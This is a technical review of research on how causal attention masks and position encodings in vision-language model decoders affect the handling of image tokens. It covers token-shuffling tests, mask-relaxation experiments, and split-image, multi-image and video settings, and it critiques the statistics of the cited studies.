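Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, ran this test on LLaVA-1.5-7B without retraining it.

| Benchmark | Original order | Shuffled | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (questions about photographs) | 78.2 | 77.35 | −0.85 |
| POPE (is an object present?) | 87.3 | 87.10 | −0.2 |
| GQA (many questions about relations) | 61.36 | 58.62 | −2.74 |
| CV-Bench 2D (relations and counting) | 56.59 | 56.26 | −0.33 |

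They conclude that the decoder treats an image largely as a "bag of tokens", and they blame the length of the image vectors. At the decoder's input, image tokens have lengths of roughly 10 to 1,000, and text tokens 0.3 to 1. An attention score can be written as

s = ‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos φ / √d

and RoPE affects only the angle φ. In their account, long image vectors produce very large scores, the model learns to scale these down so that it can still write coherent text, and the low attention weights that result leave position little influence.

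This account has a problem, because Vicuna normalises each token's vector before computing queries and keys, so an image vector a hundred times longer does not produce a key a hundred times longer. Length matters more when the layer adds its attention update to the old vector, because an update of ordinary size barely changes a very long vector. Image tokens would then keep mostly their own content through the early layers, whichever patches they could attend to. That would also make the model insensitive to shuffling, but it can't be the whole explanation, since LLaVA-1.5 loses about 8% of its performance when researchers remove the attention updates to image tokens without retraining.

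Qi and colleagues also retrained the model with image vectors scaled to the length of text vectors. Its CV-Bench 2D score rose by 3.3 points, and its accuracy on their synthetic test of spatial questions rose from 56.6% to 59.3%. This suggests that vector length affects spatial answers. Shuffling the rescaled model's image tokens would test their explanation more directly.

The small drops may be due more to the benchmarks than to the decoder. When the researchers retrained LLaVA-1.5 with fewer and fewer image tokens, down to a single one, no score on the standard benchmarks fell by more than 8.5%. A single token has no order, so a benchmark on which a one-token model scores nearly as well cannot show much about whether order matters. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version of *Beyond Semantics* found that shuffling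 sharply lowers LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on a synthetic benchmark without shortcuts that let a model ignore order.

### Flips that cancel in the average

Individual answers can also change even when accuracy barely does. Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TIVS*, shuffled the image tokens of TinyLLaVA, which has a 1.1-billion-parameter decoder, and compared its answers question by question. They used 192 POPE questions about 32 images and three random shuffles. Accuracy was 79.17% with the original order and averaged 78.99% across the shuffles, but 4.69% of the answers changed.

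For yes/no questions, every changed answer either turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Over M questions,

change in accuracy = (gained − lost) / M

flip rate = (gained + lost) / M

The three shuffles gave 576 answers in total. The published percentages imply that 27 of them flipped, 14 from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right, for a net loss of one correct answer.

Some flips would happen with almost any disturbance. When Qiao and colleagues kept the order but rounded the image features to 8 bits, 7 answers (3.65%) flipped, compared with an average of 9 per shuffle. Many of the flipped answers were probably already close to the boundary between yes and no. The test can still detect severe damage, since replacing the features with random vectors of similar mean and spread cut accuracy to 51–54%, close to guessing.

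This test cannot detect a small effect. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from −3.47 to +3.30 points, so the data are compatible with a larger loss than any that Qi and colleagues measured. When gains and losses nearly balance, the standard error of the change is about √(F/M), where F is the flip rate and M is the number of questions. With F = 0.0469 and M = 192, the standard error is 1.6 points and the interval is about ±3 points, close to the published one. Narrowing the interval to ±0.5 points would take around 7,200 independent questions.

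Qiao and colleagues' other runs are even smaller. On 48 POPE questions, shuffling left TinyLLaVA with two fewer correct answers, SmolVLM-256M with two more, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B with the same number. On 48 MMBench questions, TinyLLaVA went from 32 correct answers to 29. On 48 ChartQA questions, it got 8 right with or without shuffling, which is too few to show whether order matters for charts.

### What a shuffle leaves in place

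Even a very large shuffling study would not measure how much the causal mask hurts performance, because the mask still blocks one direction of attention in every pair of image tokens. A random shuffle only reverses which direction is blocked in about half of the 165,600 pairs. On average, the top left patch can then attend to about 288 more patches, and the bottom right patch to about 288 fewer.

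Shuffling image tokens compares one causal order with another, and in every order some patches can attend to almost no others. A decoder that would do better with two-way attention could still score the same under every order, because each order helps some patches and harms others. We would expect scores to stay the same under shuffling if the mask were irrelevant, but also if its harm were spread evenly over patches that matter about equally.

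If the answers do change, the cause could still be the position encoding, because moving a token also changes its position label (the number or numbers the encoding uses).

Shuffling also leaves the vectors intact, and they can still carry each patch's place in the grid. Cui, Prakash and colleagues showed that the encoder's record of position can outweigh a token's place in the decoder's sequence. Cui, Yang and colleagues tested the same idea by leaving the pixels unchanged and editing only the position code inside the encoder, giving each patch the column number it would have in a mirror image. On left–right questions from CV-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B then gave the same answer as they did for an actual mirror image 84% to 93% of the time.

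With two options, any disturbance that changes the answer produces the "flipped" one, and shifting the code by half the grid also changed most answers. On What'sUp, a second benchmark with four options (left, right, on and under), 72% to 95% of the left–right answers that had been correct for both the original and the flipped image changed to the opposite side. If the encoder supplies left and right in this way, shuffling its outputs does not remove the information.

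POPE makes the test easier still, because the decoder can confirm that an image contains a dog without knowing where the dog is.

### Separating the mask from the position labels

A better experiment would treat a token's seat and its label separately. The seat is the token's place in the sequence, which determines what the causal mask lets it attend to. The label determines the rotation that RoPE applies. An ordinary shuffle changes both, but software can also move a token and let it keep its old label, or leave it in place and give it a new one. Running each version under the causal mask and the image-bidirectional mask gives six conditions:

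| Change to the image tokens | Effect under the causal mask | Effect under the image-bidirectional mask |
|---|---|---|
| New seats, old labels | causal order alone | none |
| Old seats, new labels | position encoding alone | position encoding alone |
| New seats, new labels (ordinary shuffle) | both together | position encoding alone |

The table lists "none" because, without a causal mask between image tokens, the decoder is permutation equivariant, so moving the tokens to new places in the sequence with their position labels changes nothing apart from rounding. This condition is a useful check on the code. If an ordinary shuffle does much more damage under the causal mask than under the image-bidirectional one, causal order is probably responsible, and moving the tokens with their position labels should by itself cause the same damage under the causal mask.

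Ideally, the test would use a separate model trained with each mask, like the pairs that Wu, Kim and Akata trained. The questions should depend on layout and small details, and the results should include how often answers change as well as accuracy. Even then, shuffling would show only how much token order matters under each mask. The effect of the mask itself is the difference between the two models with the tokens in their normal order.

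The full experiment is a proposal, but Cui, Yang and colleagues ran most of the causal half. For most tests, they mirrored the token order instead of randomizing it, reversing the columns for left–right questions and the rows for up–down questions. The table gives the share of Qwen2.5-VL's answers that changed.

| Change in the decoder | Left–right, 3B | Left–right, 7B | Up–down, 3B | Up–down, 7B |
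|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored seats, old labels | 2.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% | 18.7% |
| Old seats, mirrored labels | 0.8% | 0.3% | 5.2% | 11.6% |
| Column-by-column seats, old labels | 3.1% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 15.4% |

Answers to left–right questions barely depend on the causal order of the image tokens. On questions that each model answered correctly for both the original and the flipped image, mirroring the tokens' order in the sequence changed only 2.0% of answers in InternVL3-2B and 0.3% in Qwen3-VL-4B. Mirroring the tokens' position labels is a less informative test in Qwen2.5-VL, because that model encodes width with very slow rotations, which the edit hardly changes. In InternVL3-2B, the same edit changes the rotations by at least about fifty times as much, but it still changed only 2.5% of answers.

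The decoder's order may serve as a weak backup. When the researchers removed the encoder's column information, left–right accuracy fell to about 50%, which is what guessing would score. Only 47 questions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 44 in InternVL3-2B still passed the two-image check. Mirroring seats and labels together flipped about 30% of those. (InternVL3-2B also makes some use of the order of separately encoded pieces of an image.)

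The up–down results are better evidence for an effect of the mask than the ordinary shuffling studies. The tokens kept their vectors and labels, and only the causal order changed, yet more than a sixth of the answers changed. Among questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly for both the original and the vertically flipped image, mirroring the rows changed 20.8% of answers and random row shuffles changed 11.2%. Every change on these questions turned a right answer into a wrong one, so no corrections offset the errors. Cui, Yang and colleagues could not establish that the extra changes from mirroring came from reversing the direction in particular, so the results don't show that the model works out "above" and "below" from the order of the rows.

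Part of the effect may come from unfamiliar input. Qwen2.5-VL labels each image token with a row and a column. In the normal order, a token can attend to patches on its left and right, because the rows above it are complete, but never to patches in lower rows. Reversing the rows makes it attend to lower patches, which never happened in training on single images. Reversing the columns adds no new direction, because tokens already attend to both sides. This would explain why vertical changes do more harm, and it would mean that some of the 18.7% comes from the unfamiliar order and not from a limitation that affects the model in normal use. A model trained with the image-bidirectional mask would have attended in all directions during training.

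### Moving an object around the image

In *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2024) moved the object rather than shuffling the tokens. They cut 3,000 objects out of photographs, pasted each one onto a plain grey image at 144 positions in turn, and asked two LLaVA-type models whether the object was in the image. They trained both models for the test, one with image tokens in raster order and the other with the order reversed, so that the bottom right patch came first.

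The raster model recognised 1,013 of the 3,000 objects in the top left corner, but 1,563 at one position in the tenth of the twelve rows. It generally did better in the lower part of the image, while the reversed model did better in the upper part. Since both models used the same kind of encoder and were tested on the same pictures, the order of the tokens in the decoder must cause much of this difference.

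Xing and colleagues blame RoPE's bias towards patches near the question. But reversing the patch order also reverses which patches can attend to which. In both models, the patches that did better were closer to the question and also had more earlier patches to attend to, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes. Distance alone also doesn't explain why the raster model did worse in the bottom row, which is nearest to the question, than in the three rows above it.

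Their remedy, concentric causal attention, also changes both. It numbers the patches in square rings from the edge of the image to the centre, so a 24 by 24 grid needs 12 position labels instead of 576. A patch can attend to its own ring and every ring outside it. The top left patch can therefore attend to the 92 patches of the outer ring, including itself, whereas in raster order it can attend only to itself. This mask blocks 147,488 ordered pairs instead of 165,600. An improvement could come from the shorter distances, from the extra links, or from giving central patches the most context.

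The size of the improvement is also doubtful. Xing and colleagues report that accuracy on POPE's main set of photographs rose from 81.38% to 86.86%, but they took the lower figure from an earlier paper. Qi and colleagues measured 87.3 for unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B, and Wu, Kim and Akata's causal model with CLIP scored 86.8. Most of the gain may come from how the earlier paper ran the baseline, although studies don't all compute POPE scores the same way. Scores on other benchmarks changed less consistently. GQA rose from 62.0 to 63.1, for example, but TextVQA fell from 58.2 to 57.8.

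Later proposals often combine the same two changes. *C^2ROPE* (2026) found attention concentrated on the lower right image tokens, near the question, and on the first tokens of the sequence. It gives image tokens two-dimensional position labels and adjusts the causal mask according to distance in the picture. *MCA-LLaVA* (2025) attributes location bias to RoPE and measures distance as steps across plus steps down, instead of steps along the sequence. A better score with the new distances would show that the old ones were harmful, but not whether the mask was harmful too.

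Newer models don't all favour the bottom of the image. Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Bias to Balance*, arranged nine pictures in a 3 by 3 grid and asked whether any of them matched a caption. The matching picture appeared in each cell in turn, for 10,000 captions. These are the accuracies by row, from left to right:

| Model | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 68.9, 77.6, 70.9 | 58.5, 69.8, 62.5 | 55.2, 63.9, 57.2 |
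| Gemma 3 12B | 83.8, 83.1, 78.1 | 85.1, 84.4, 79.0 | 84.4, 82.9, 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.9, 80.0, 81.7 | 83.8, 81.7, 83.6 | 84.2, 82.6, 83.1 |

LLaVA-NeXT did best in the top row, the opposite of Xing and colleagues' raster model, but it encodes a large image in pieces and so does not use a simple raster order. Gemma 3 did about six points worse in the right-hand column than in the other two. A causal mask between patches cannot cause this location bias, because Gemma 3's image tokens attend to each other in both directions. Distance to the question does not explain it well either, because that distance differs far more between rows than between columns.

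Zhu and colleagues then gave every image token the same position label, without retraining or changing the mask. In LLaVA-NeXT, average accuracy rose from 65.0% to 96.4%, and the differences between cells almost vanished. However, the matching picture was always present, so the right answer was always yes, and a model that answered yes to everything would score 100% in every cell. The change may simply have made LLaVA-NeXT more likely to answer yes, so the gain does not establish that position encoding, rather than the mask, caused the differences. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same change lowered average accuracy from 82.5% to 81.3% and made the differences between cells slightly larger. A revised version of the paper attributes the problem to the causal mask instead, but its new remedy adds global context to each image token and leaves the mask unchanged, so it does not isolate the mask's effect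 either.

Xing and colleagues' pasted-object test has the same weakness, because every object they asked about was in the picture. Adding questions about absent objects would distinguish better recognition from a greater tendency to answer yes. Wu, Kim and Akata found with linear probes that the top left corner is at a disadvantage. Running the expanded test on two models trained with different masks but the same position labels would show whether this disadvantage also affects answers about small objects in that corner.

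## Answer accuracy when the mask is relaxed

Shuffling image tokens still leaves just under half of the links between them blocked. To find out whether blocking these links reduces accuracy, researchers have to unblock them. They can change the mask in a trained model, which may understate the value of links the decoder never learned to use, or train a new model with a different mask, which adds chance differences between training runs.

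### Changing the mask in a finished model

Pei and colleagues took LLaVA models trained with the causal mask and opened parts of the mask while the models processed the prompt. Their first mask, which opens later images, is the image-bidirectional mask. If I is the set of image positions and T the set of later text positions, the other two are:

Later text: M(i, j) = 0 if j ≤ i, or if i is in I and j is in T, and −∞ otherwise.

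Both: M(i, j) = 0 if j ≤ i, or if i is in I, and −∞ otherwise.

For one image of 576 tokens followed by a 50-token question, the image-bidirectional mask opens 165,600 links, while the later-text mask opens 28,800.

Pei and colleagues tested LLaVA-7B on ALFRED, a set of dialogues about household tasks. They scored its outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the word sequence of an output matches a reference text. Relaxing the image part of the mask raised the score from 15.29 to 15.55, while relaxing the text part lowered it to 0.11.

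So the trained decoder stays accurate when image tokens gain new attention links to each other, but not when text tokens do. A model can still work well with two-way attention across its whole prompt if it is trained that way, as PaliGemma was. Stable accuracy is weak evidence that the new links between image tokens help. The gain on ALFRED is under 2%, and accuracy would also hold if the decoder's image tokens barely used information from each other.

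The other tasks come from MileBench, a collection of benchmarks with several images or video frames per question. The scores are accuracies, except for the two tasks about describing differences, which use ROUGE-L.

| Task | 7B, causal | 7B, later images | 7B, later text | 7B, both | 13B, causal | 13B, later images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action localization | 23.0 | 25.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
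| Action sequence | 44.5 | 44.0 | 43.5 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| State change | 30.0 | 32.5 | 30.5 | 31.5 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Describing differences (photographs) | 16.2 | 16.7 | 16.5 | 17.1 | 15.8 | 14.3 |
| Describing differences (rendered objects) | 16.6 | 17.7 | 18.1 | 18.7 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 45.0 | 43.0 | 44.5 | 43.0 | 45.5 | 46.5 |
| OCR-VQA (book covers) | 22.5 | 22.0 | 23.0 | 22.5 | 45.5 | 41.5 |
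| Textbook QA | 32.0 | 38.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 52.5 |

The small number of questions can explain the differences between columns. Most tasks have 200, so one question is worth half a point, which is the whole gain on OCR-VQA from allowing attention to later text. Variation between training runs can't explain the differences, because each model has the same weights in every column.

The 6.5-point gain on Textbook QA is a net gain of 13 questions out of 200. By the same calculation as for the shuffling studies, this is more than chance would usually produce if at most about 44 answers changed. But it is the largest gain among dozens of comparisons, and opening the mask to later images in the 13B model gained only six questions.

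Pei and colleagues conclude that the best mask depends on the task, with access to later text helping on text-heavy images and access to later images helping on visual relations. Their full results don't divide so clearly. They credit the Textbook QA gain (labeled TextVQA in one place) to later text, but unmasking only later images gives the same score of 38.5. For rendered objects, one table credits a score of 18.1 to later images, while the full results list it under later text. They also found that answers to spatial questions about driving scenes got worse when image tokens could attend to later text.

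Letting the decoder attend to later images raised the average score across all 13 tasks in the full results by 1.2 points in the 7B model and 0.3 points in the 13B model. Even these gains are weak evidence of how the mask affects patches within one picture, because LLaVA's encoder processes each picture separately and the relaxed mask also connects patches from different pictures.

*Rethinking Visual Token Reduction in LVLMs Under Cross-Modal Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar tolerance in a method that discards image tokens to save computation. The method ranks tokens by the attention between them, and removing the causal mask from that attention gave comparable or slightly better results at every number of tokens kept. This suggests that attention from earlier to later tokens, which the mask blocks during training, gives sensible scores, at least for choosing which tokens to keep.

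### Folding later attention into the first token

Pei and colleagues also propose a cheaper method, which keeps the causal mask but tries to preserve some of the effect of the later links. For each image token *i*, it computes the scores for the later positions that one of the three masks would open. It slides a window of *k* positions over those scores, takes the largest score in each window, and adds the results together:

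C(i) = Σₛ max(s(i, i+s), …, s(i, i+s+k−1))

The layer then adds C(i) to token *i*'s score for the first token. The first token is a natural choice because language models often give it a lot of attention whatever it contains, a pattern called an attention sink. Finally, the layer blocks later positions as usual and computes the attention weights.

Folding in later image attention preserved much of the average gain. The 7B model gained 0.8 points over the 13 tasks instead of 1.2, and it still scored 38.5 on Textbook QA.

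Pei and colleagues describe this as compressing later visual information into earlier positions, but their equations move only attention scores. The later tokens' value vectors, which hold the content that attention passes on, never reach token *i*. Token *i* receives only one number per attention head, which changes how much attention it pays to the first token compared with the other earlier ones. The Textbook QA gain therefore probably doesn't come from the content of later patches. The method might even help by reducing exchange between patches, since extra weight on the first token leaves less for the others.

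Small gains here also warrant caution because the researchers tuned the size of the merged region for each dataset and added fixed biases for some tasks.

The speed advantage is also less important than it looks. Folding cut the time per generated token from 64.1 to 26.4 milliseconds for the later-images mask, but the slowdown it removed probably comes from how the researchers implemented the open masks. A decoder can normally store the image tokens' keys and values after processing the prompt, so two-way attention between image tokens should add almost nothing to each later step.

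### Letting image tokens attend to the question

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Understanding*, trained models whose image tokens can attend to the question after the image but not to later image tokens. They call this modality-mutual attention. The mask is the same as Pei and colleagues' later-text mask, but here the models are trained with it, so their weights can adapt.

Because the encoder never receives the question, no amount of mixing inside it could replace this access.

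Wang and colleagues used the new mask only in the second training stage because the first trains the model to predict captions word by word. If image tokens could attend to the caption, information about later words would reach earlier positions through them, revealing the words the model is supposed to predict. In the second stage, the mask lets image tokens attend to the question but not the answer.

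They compared the masks using a SigLIP encoder and three small decoders. The averages below cover nine benchmarks and exclude MME, which uses a different scale, and MMMU, for reasons explained later.

| Decoder | Causal | Image-bidirectional | Question open to image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.4 | 48.8 | 51.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 50.5 | 53.8 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.0 | 55.1 | 57.9 |

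Letting image tokens attend to the question raised the average score by about six points, roughly twice the gain from two-way attention between image tokens. In a separate test, scores rose steadily as Wang and colleagues let image tokens attend to 10%, 30%, 50% and then all of the question. The gain also appeared with a larger decoder, Qwen3-8B, whose average on vision-centric tests rose from 64.3 to 68.0.

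The question itself may not account for all of this gain, because the new mask also lets information pass indirectly between patches. A question word can attend to every image token in one layer. In the next layer, the top left image token can attend to that word and pick up information about the bottom right. This partly undoes the causal mask between patches, even though earlier patches still can't attend directly to later ones.

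A cleaner test would put the question before the image under an ordinary causal mask. Image tokens could then attend to the question, but question tokens couldn't attend to the image, so they couldn't pass on information about it. Wang and colleagues trained some models on both orders but always put the image first at test time. For Llama, training on both orders raised accuracy on CV-Bench 2D (relations and counting) from 40.4 to 46.7 but lowered it on MMBench from 57.2 to 46.9.

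Wang and colleagues say that every score is an average over three random seeds, but they don't report the spreads. In their breakdown of Phi's MMMU scores by subject, every score for the causal model and for modality-mutual attention is a multiple of 20. That suggests five questions per subject and a single run, since three different runs would rarely average to such round numbers. The scores for another method in the same table fit 30 questions per subject, so the models may not have answered the same questions. Phi with modality-mutual attention also scores 71.8 on MMBench in the main table but 70.3 in the detailed one. These problems could not easily produce a six-point gain across three decoders, but they make the smaller differences hard to trust.

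### What released models use

Google's PaliGemma is the clearest case of a released model with a published comparison. Beyer and colleagues gave it a prefix mask, which lets image and prompt tokens attend to each other in both directions, so that image tokens would have access to the task. They also trained one variant with a causal mask on the prompt and another with a causal mask on both the prompt and the image tokens. Both variants worked, but less well than the prefix mask. Patches in the first variant could still attend to each other in both directions, so blocked links between patches can't explain its lower scores. Those scores are consistent with image tokens benefiting from access to the task.

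Gemma 3's image-bidirectional mask is weak evidence that two-way attention helps, because there is no matched causal version to compare it with. A developer might choose this kind of mask because images have no natural order, because an earlier model used it, or because of unpublished tests.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) does not specify which mask the decoder uses for image tokens. Its phrase "non-causal attention" refers to the vision encoder. The report also does not compare masks, although one Gemma 4 model has no vision encoder and so depends entirely on its decoder to connect patches.

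The Allen Institute for AI did publish a test. Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molmo2*, let all image tokens attend to each other, even when they come from different pictures or video frames. To check this choice, they trained 4-billion-parameter models on video data alone:

| Model | Average on video questions | Caption score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Molmo2 design | 64.8 | 39.5 |
| Causal attention between image tokens | 64.4 | 38.5 |
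| No time labels on frames | 64.5 | 37.4 |
| Fewer image tokens per frame | 64.3 | 37.0 |

Clark and colleagues call the gains from two-way attention notable, which seems too strong for 0.4 points on questions. The caption gain is more convincing, because a long, detailed caption tests many more facts than a multiple-choice answer, but the time labels and the number of tokens both mattered more than two-way attention. The table doesn't show the spread between runs. Since the encoder processes each frame separately, the test is better evidence about connecting frames than about mixing patches within an image.

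Qwen3-VL keeps the causal mask and competes well with Molmo2. Both 8-billion-parameter models use a Qwen3 decoder. In Clark and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-VL scores higher on documents (96.1 against 93.2 on DocVQA) and charts (89.6 against 86.0 on ChartQA), while Molmo2 scores much higher on a difficult counting test (88.5 against 65.0). The models differ in their encoders and training data, so these gaps don't measure the effect of the mask. The results do show that a model with a causal mask can do well on dense text, and that other choices can easily outweigh the mask's effect.

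### Which gains are larger than noise

The question-access results don't bear directly on whether the encoder makes two-way attention between patches unnecessary. For that, the relevant comparison in Wang and colleagues' study is between the causal and image-bidirectional masks. These are the changes in points:

| Benchmark | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3.5-mini | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench 2D (relations and counting) | +6.8 | +9.2 | +5.4 |
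| CV-Bench 3D (depth and distance) | +3.1 | +5.2 | +5.6 |
| LLaVA-W (open-ended questions) | +7.5 | +5.8 | +4.5 |
| MM-Vet (open-ended, mixed skills) | +6.1 | +5.0 | +3.9 |
| MMBench (multiple choice, many skills) | +3.5 | +3.4 | +3.7 |
| POPE (is an object present?) | +2.4 | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | +1.1 | +0.9 | +1.5 |
| SEED (multiple choice, images only) | +0.2 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
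| MathVista (mathematics with images) | +0.2 | −2.9 | −0.3 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, since 25 of the 27 scores rose. On POPE, the gain is about five times the typical difference between two runs of LLaVA-1.5, but the gains on SEED and the mixed results on MathVista could easily be noise.

The largest gains are on CV-Bench and open-ended questions, but they don't show that two-way attention improves spatial understanding in general. Phi's detailed scores suggest that counting benefits most. On MME, which scores each category out of 200, counting rose from 98.3 to 135, while position fell from 96.7 to 77.6. On MMBench, Phi improved on fine-grained questions that compare several objects (53.1 to 60.1), but not on reasoning about relations (66.7 to 65.6). Counting and comparison both require combining information from separate parts of a picture, so it makes sense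 that they would benefit.

These gains are much larger than those in most other matched comparisons. In Kim and colleagues' LLaViT, the same mask change gave only small average gains, mostly on text and charts. It gave no consistent gain across Wu and colleagues' models.

The connector may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues used a resampler, which condenses the whole image into 144 learned summaries instead of passing on one token per patch. That sequence has no top left patch short of context, so their gain can't come from the problem Wu and colleagues found with that patch. It could come from letting the summaries exchange information in both directions, but that would be weak evidence about models whose image tokens follow raster order.

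Training length may matter too. The second stage covered about 320,000 examples, less than half as many as in LLaVA-1.5. Even with the image-bidirectional mask, all three models scored below 55 on CV-Bench 2D, while Qi and colleagues measured 56.6 for ordinary LLaVA-1.5. Two-way attention might mainly help a decoder learn faster, in which case longer training would shrink its advantage. Wang and colleagues trained a version of their own model for longer, but they did not train a causal counterpart to compare it with.

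One recent result is mild evidence against the idea that the mask affects how quickly a model learns to use images. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained only the connector between a vision encoder and a fixed 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 decoder. The training loss plateaued and then dropped sharply. To find out why, they varied the mask and the positions of the image tokens, and all four combinations showed the same plateau and drop. Because the decoder was fixed, the experiment can't show whether a decoder trained along with the connector would learn faster with two-way attention.

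## Where the encoder's mixing stops: split images, several images, video and models without an encoder

The redundancy argument applies only to patches that attended to each other inside the encoder. In LLaVA-1.5 that means every patch, because the encoder processes the whole image at once. But many models cut a large image into pieces and encode each piece separately, so patches in different pieces first interact in the decoder, under its causal mask. The same is usually true of patches from different photographs or video frames. In a model without an encoder, all the mixing happens in the decoder.

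### A large image in five pieces

Kim and colleagues also trained LLaViT and their baseline on split images. These models receive the whole image, shrunk to 336 by 336 pixels, plus up to four detailed pieces of the same size, which raises the image token count from 576 to as many as 2,880. The encoder processes each piece separately, so it mixes information only among the 576 tokens within a piece.

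| Ordered pairs of image tokens | All pairs | Pairs the causal mask blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Within a piece | 1,658,880 | 828,000 |
| Between pieces | 6,635,520 | 3,317,760 |
| Total | 8,294,400 | 4,145,760 |

Four fifths of all patch pairs are first processed together in the decoder, as are four fifths of the pairs that the causal mask blocks. With K pieces of equal size, the share is 1 − 1/K.

The count probably overstates the problem, because distant patches exchange mostly coarse information even when an encoder processes the whole image at once. When the image is split, a patch therefore loses its coarse context from the other pieces and, if it lies near a cut, some of its fine context too.

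The shrunken overview restores much of the coarse context. A picture of 672 by 672 pixels, for example, divides into four detailed pieces. Each overview token covers 28 by 28 pixels of the original, the area of four tokens in the detailed pieces, and the encoder has connected all the overview tokens with each other. A token in the top left piece can get coarse information about the other three pieces by attending to the overview. Under the causal mask, this works only if the overview comes before the pieces in the sequence. If it comes last, the detailed tokens can't attend to it, although the text tokens can still attend to both.

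Detail lost in shrinking the image can't be recovered from the overview. Letters 14 pixels tall span a full patch in a detailed piece but only half a patch in the overview, where they may be too small to read.

The overview also helps only partly along the cuts. The four pieces form a grid of 48 by 48 patches, and 188 of the 2,304 patches (8%) lie next to a cut, so the encoder never connects them with some of their immediate neighbours. If a cut runs through a word, the encoder processes the two halves separately, and the decoder's causal mask lets only the later half attend to the earlier one. Measuring how much the overview helps would require training models with and without it, under both the causal and the image-bidirectional mask.

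If the blocked links matter more in split images, two-way attention should help more there. LLaViT's results support this only weakly. On text and chart tests, its lead over the baseline was larger with split images than with single ones, rising from 4.8 to 5.3 points with a 3-billion-parameter decoder, from 3.9 to 5.5 with 7 billion, and from 5.7 to 8.5 with 14 billion. But on vision-centric tests, the lead shrank from 8.3 to 4.0 points with the smallest decoder and barely changed with the others. These figures combine all three of LLaViT's changes, so the effect of the mask alone is unknown.

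Some encoders save computation by letting each patch attend only to others in a local window, which can leave patches unconnected even within a piece. Fixed windows of 8 by 8 patches would divide a 24 by 24 grid into nine parts, and eight ninths of the pairs would first interact in the decoder. Shifting the windows from layer to layer, or adding a few layers of full attention, lets information cross the whole image, but with fewer opportunities to do so than in CLIP. The closest evidence comes from Yuan and colleagues, who found that removing the decoder's updates to image tokens lowered GQA scores more with ConvNeXt than with CLIP. ConvNeXt also builds up context from nearby regions.

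### Several images

Separate photographs usually have no shared overview image, so their tokens cannot interact before the decoder. With ten images of equal size, 90% of the pairs of image tokens come from different images and therefore first interact in the decoder.

In *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested the part of the mask that governs attention between images. They gave models 5 to 20 photographs and one question, such as how many cats each photograph shows, and asked for a list of answers. Most open models did better on later photographs. With 20 photographs, OpenFlamingo's accuracy rose from 36.8% at the start of the sequence to 50.2% at the end. Guessing would score 34.5%. GPT-4o did worst on photographs in the middle.

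The researchers then replaced the causal mask between images with one that either blocked all attention between images or allowed it in both directions. Both changes made accuracy more even across positions. This is better evidence about the mask than any reordering test, because the weights and the order of the images stayed the same.

The bias is more likely to arise because one-way links make an image's vectors depend on its place in the sequence than because early images lack context. Each answer depends on a single photograph, so the others add nothing useful, and blocking every link between images reduced the bias even though it removed context. OpenFlamingo's bias must have another source, because OpenFlamingo is a cross-attention model with no image tokens in the decoder's sequence.

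Accuracy could also become more even by falling on late images rather than rising on early ones. Tian and colleagues propose blending causal and two-way attention between images, without retraining. This raised average accuracy on existing multi-image benchmarks by 2 to 3%, so some of the harm is real and reversible.

They also shuffled the images in questions whose correct answer does not depend on the order. Between the best and worst orders, close to 30% of answers changed for most open models and about 25% for GPT-4o. (Comparing the two extremes exaggerates the effect of a typical shuffle.)

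Some of these errors seem to arise after the model has found the right image. *Exploring Implicit Visual Misunderstandings in Multimodal Large Language Models through Attention Analysis* (2025) reports that five reshuffles changed answer accuracy much more than they changed how reliably attention fell on the relevant image. *Logit-Attention Divergence* (2026) also describes models that attend to the correct image but give the wrong answer, and attributes this to position encodings as well as the causal mask. Poorer vectors for early images would not easily explain such mistakes.

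Comparing two views of the same room is harder, because the model has to match objects across images that the encoder may never have processed together. In *Lost in Space?*, Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) showed models two such views and asked which of two descriptions fitted the camera's movement between them. For 300 pairs, they then swapped the images, which reverses the correct answer. GPT-5 did best of the models they tested, but it reversed its answer in only 59.7% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

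This sounds like strong sensitivity to order, but a model that is merely bad at the task would do about as poorly. If a model is right with probability p, independently for each order, it reverses its answer with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

because it must be right both times or wrong both times. GPT-5 scored 0.64 to 0.66 on the task itself. Taking p = 0.65 gives 54.5%, and with 300 pairs the observed 59.7% is within two standard errors of that. The swap also changes the causal order and the position labels together, and researchers outside OpenAI cannot change GPT-5's mask to separate them.

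Deng and colleagues found that most recent models answer left-right questions about a single image very well. Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 93.2% on these questions but scored no better than chance on camera movement. This gap is what one would expect if models struggle when patches can interact only in the decoder, but it doesn't show that the encoder's boundary is responsible, because inferring a camera's movement is also a harder problem.

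### Video and views of a room

When an encoder processes a video frame by frame, nearly all pairs of image tokens first interact in the decoder. *Pts3D-LLM* (2025) uses 32 views of a room with 196 tokens each, so each token has interacted with about 3% of the 6,272 tokens before they enter the decoder. The model answers questions about the room, describes objects in it and locates them. Each token's vector encodes its 3D position and includes features from a separate network that processes the room's geometry.

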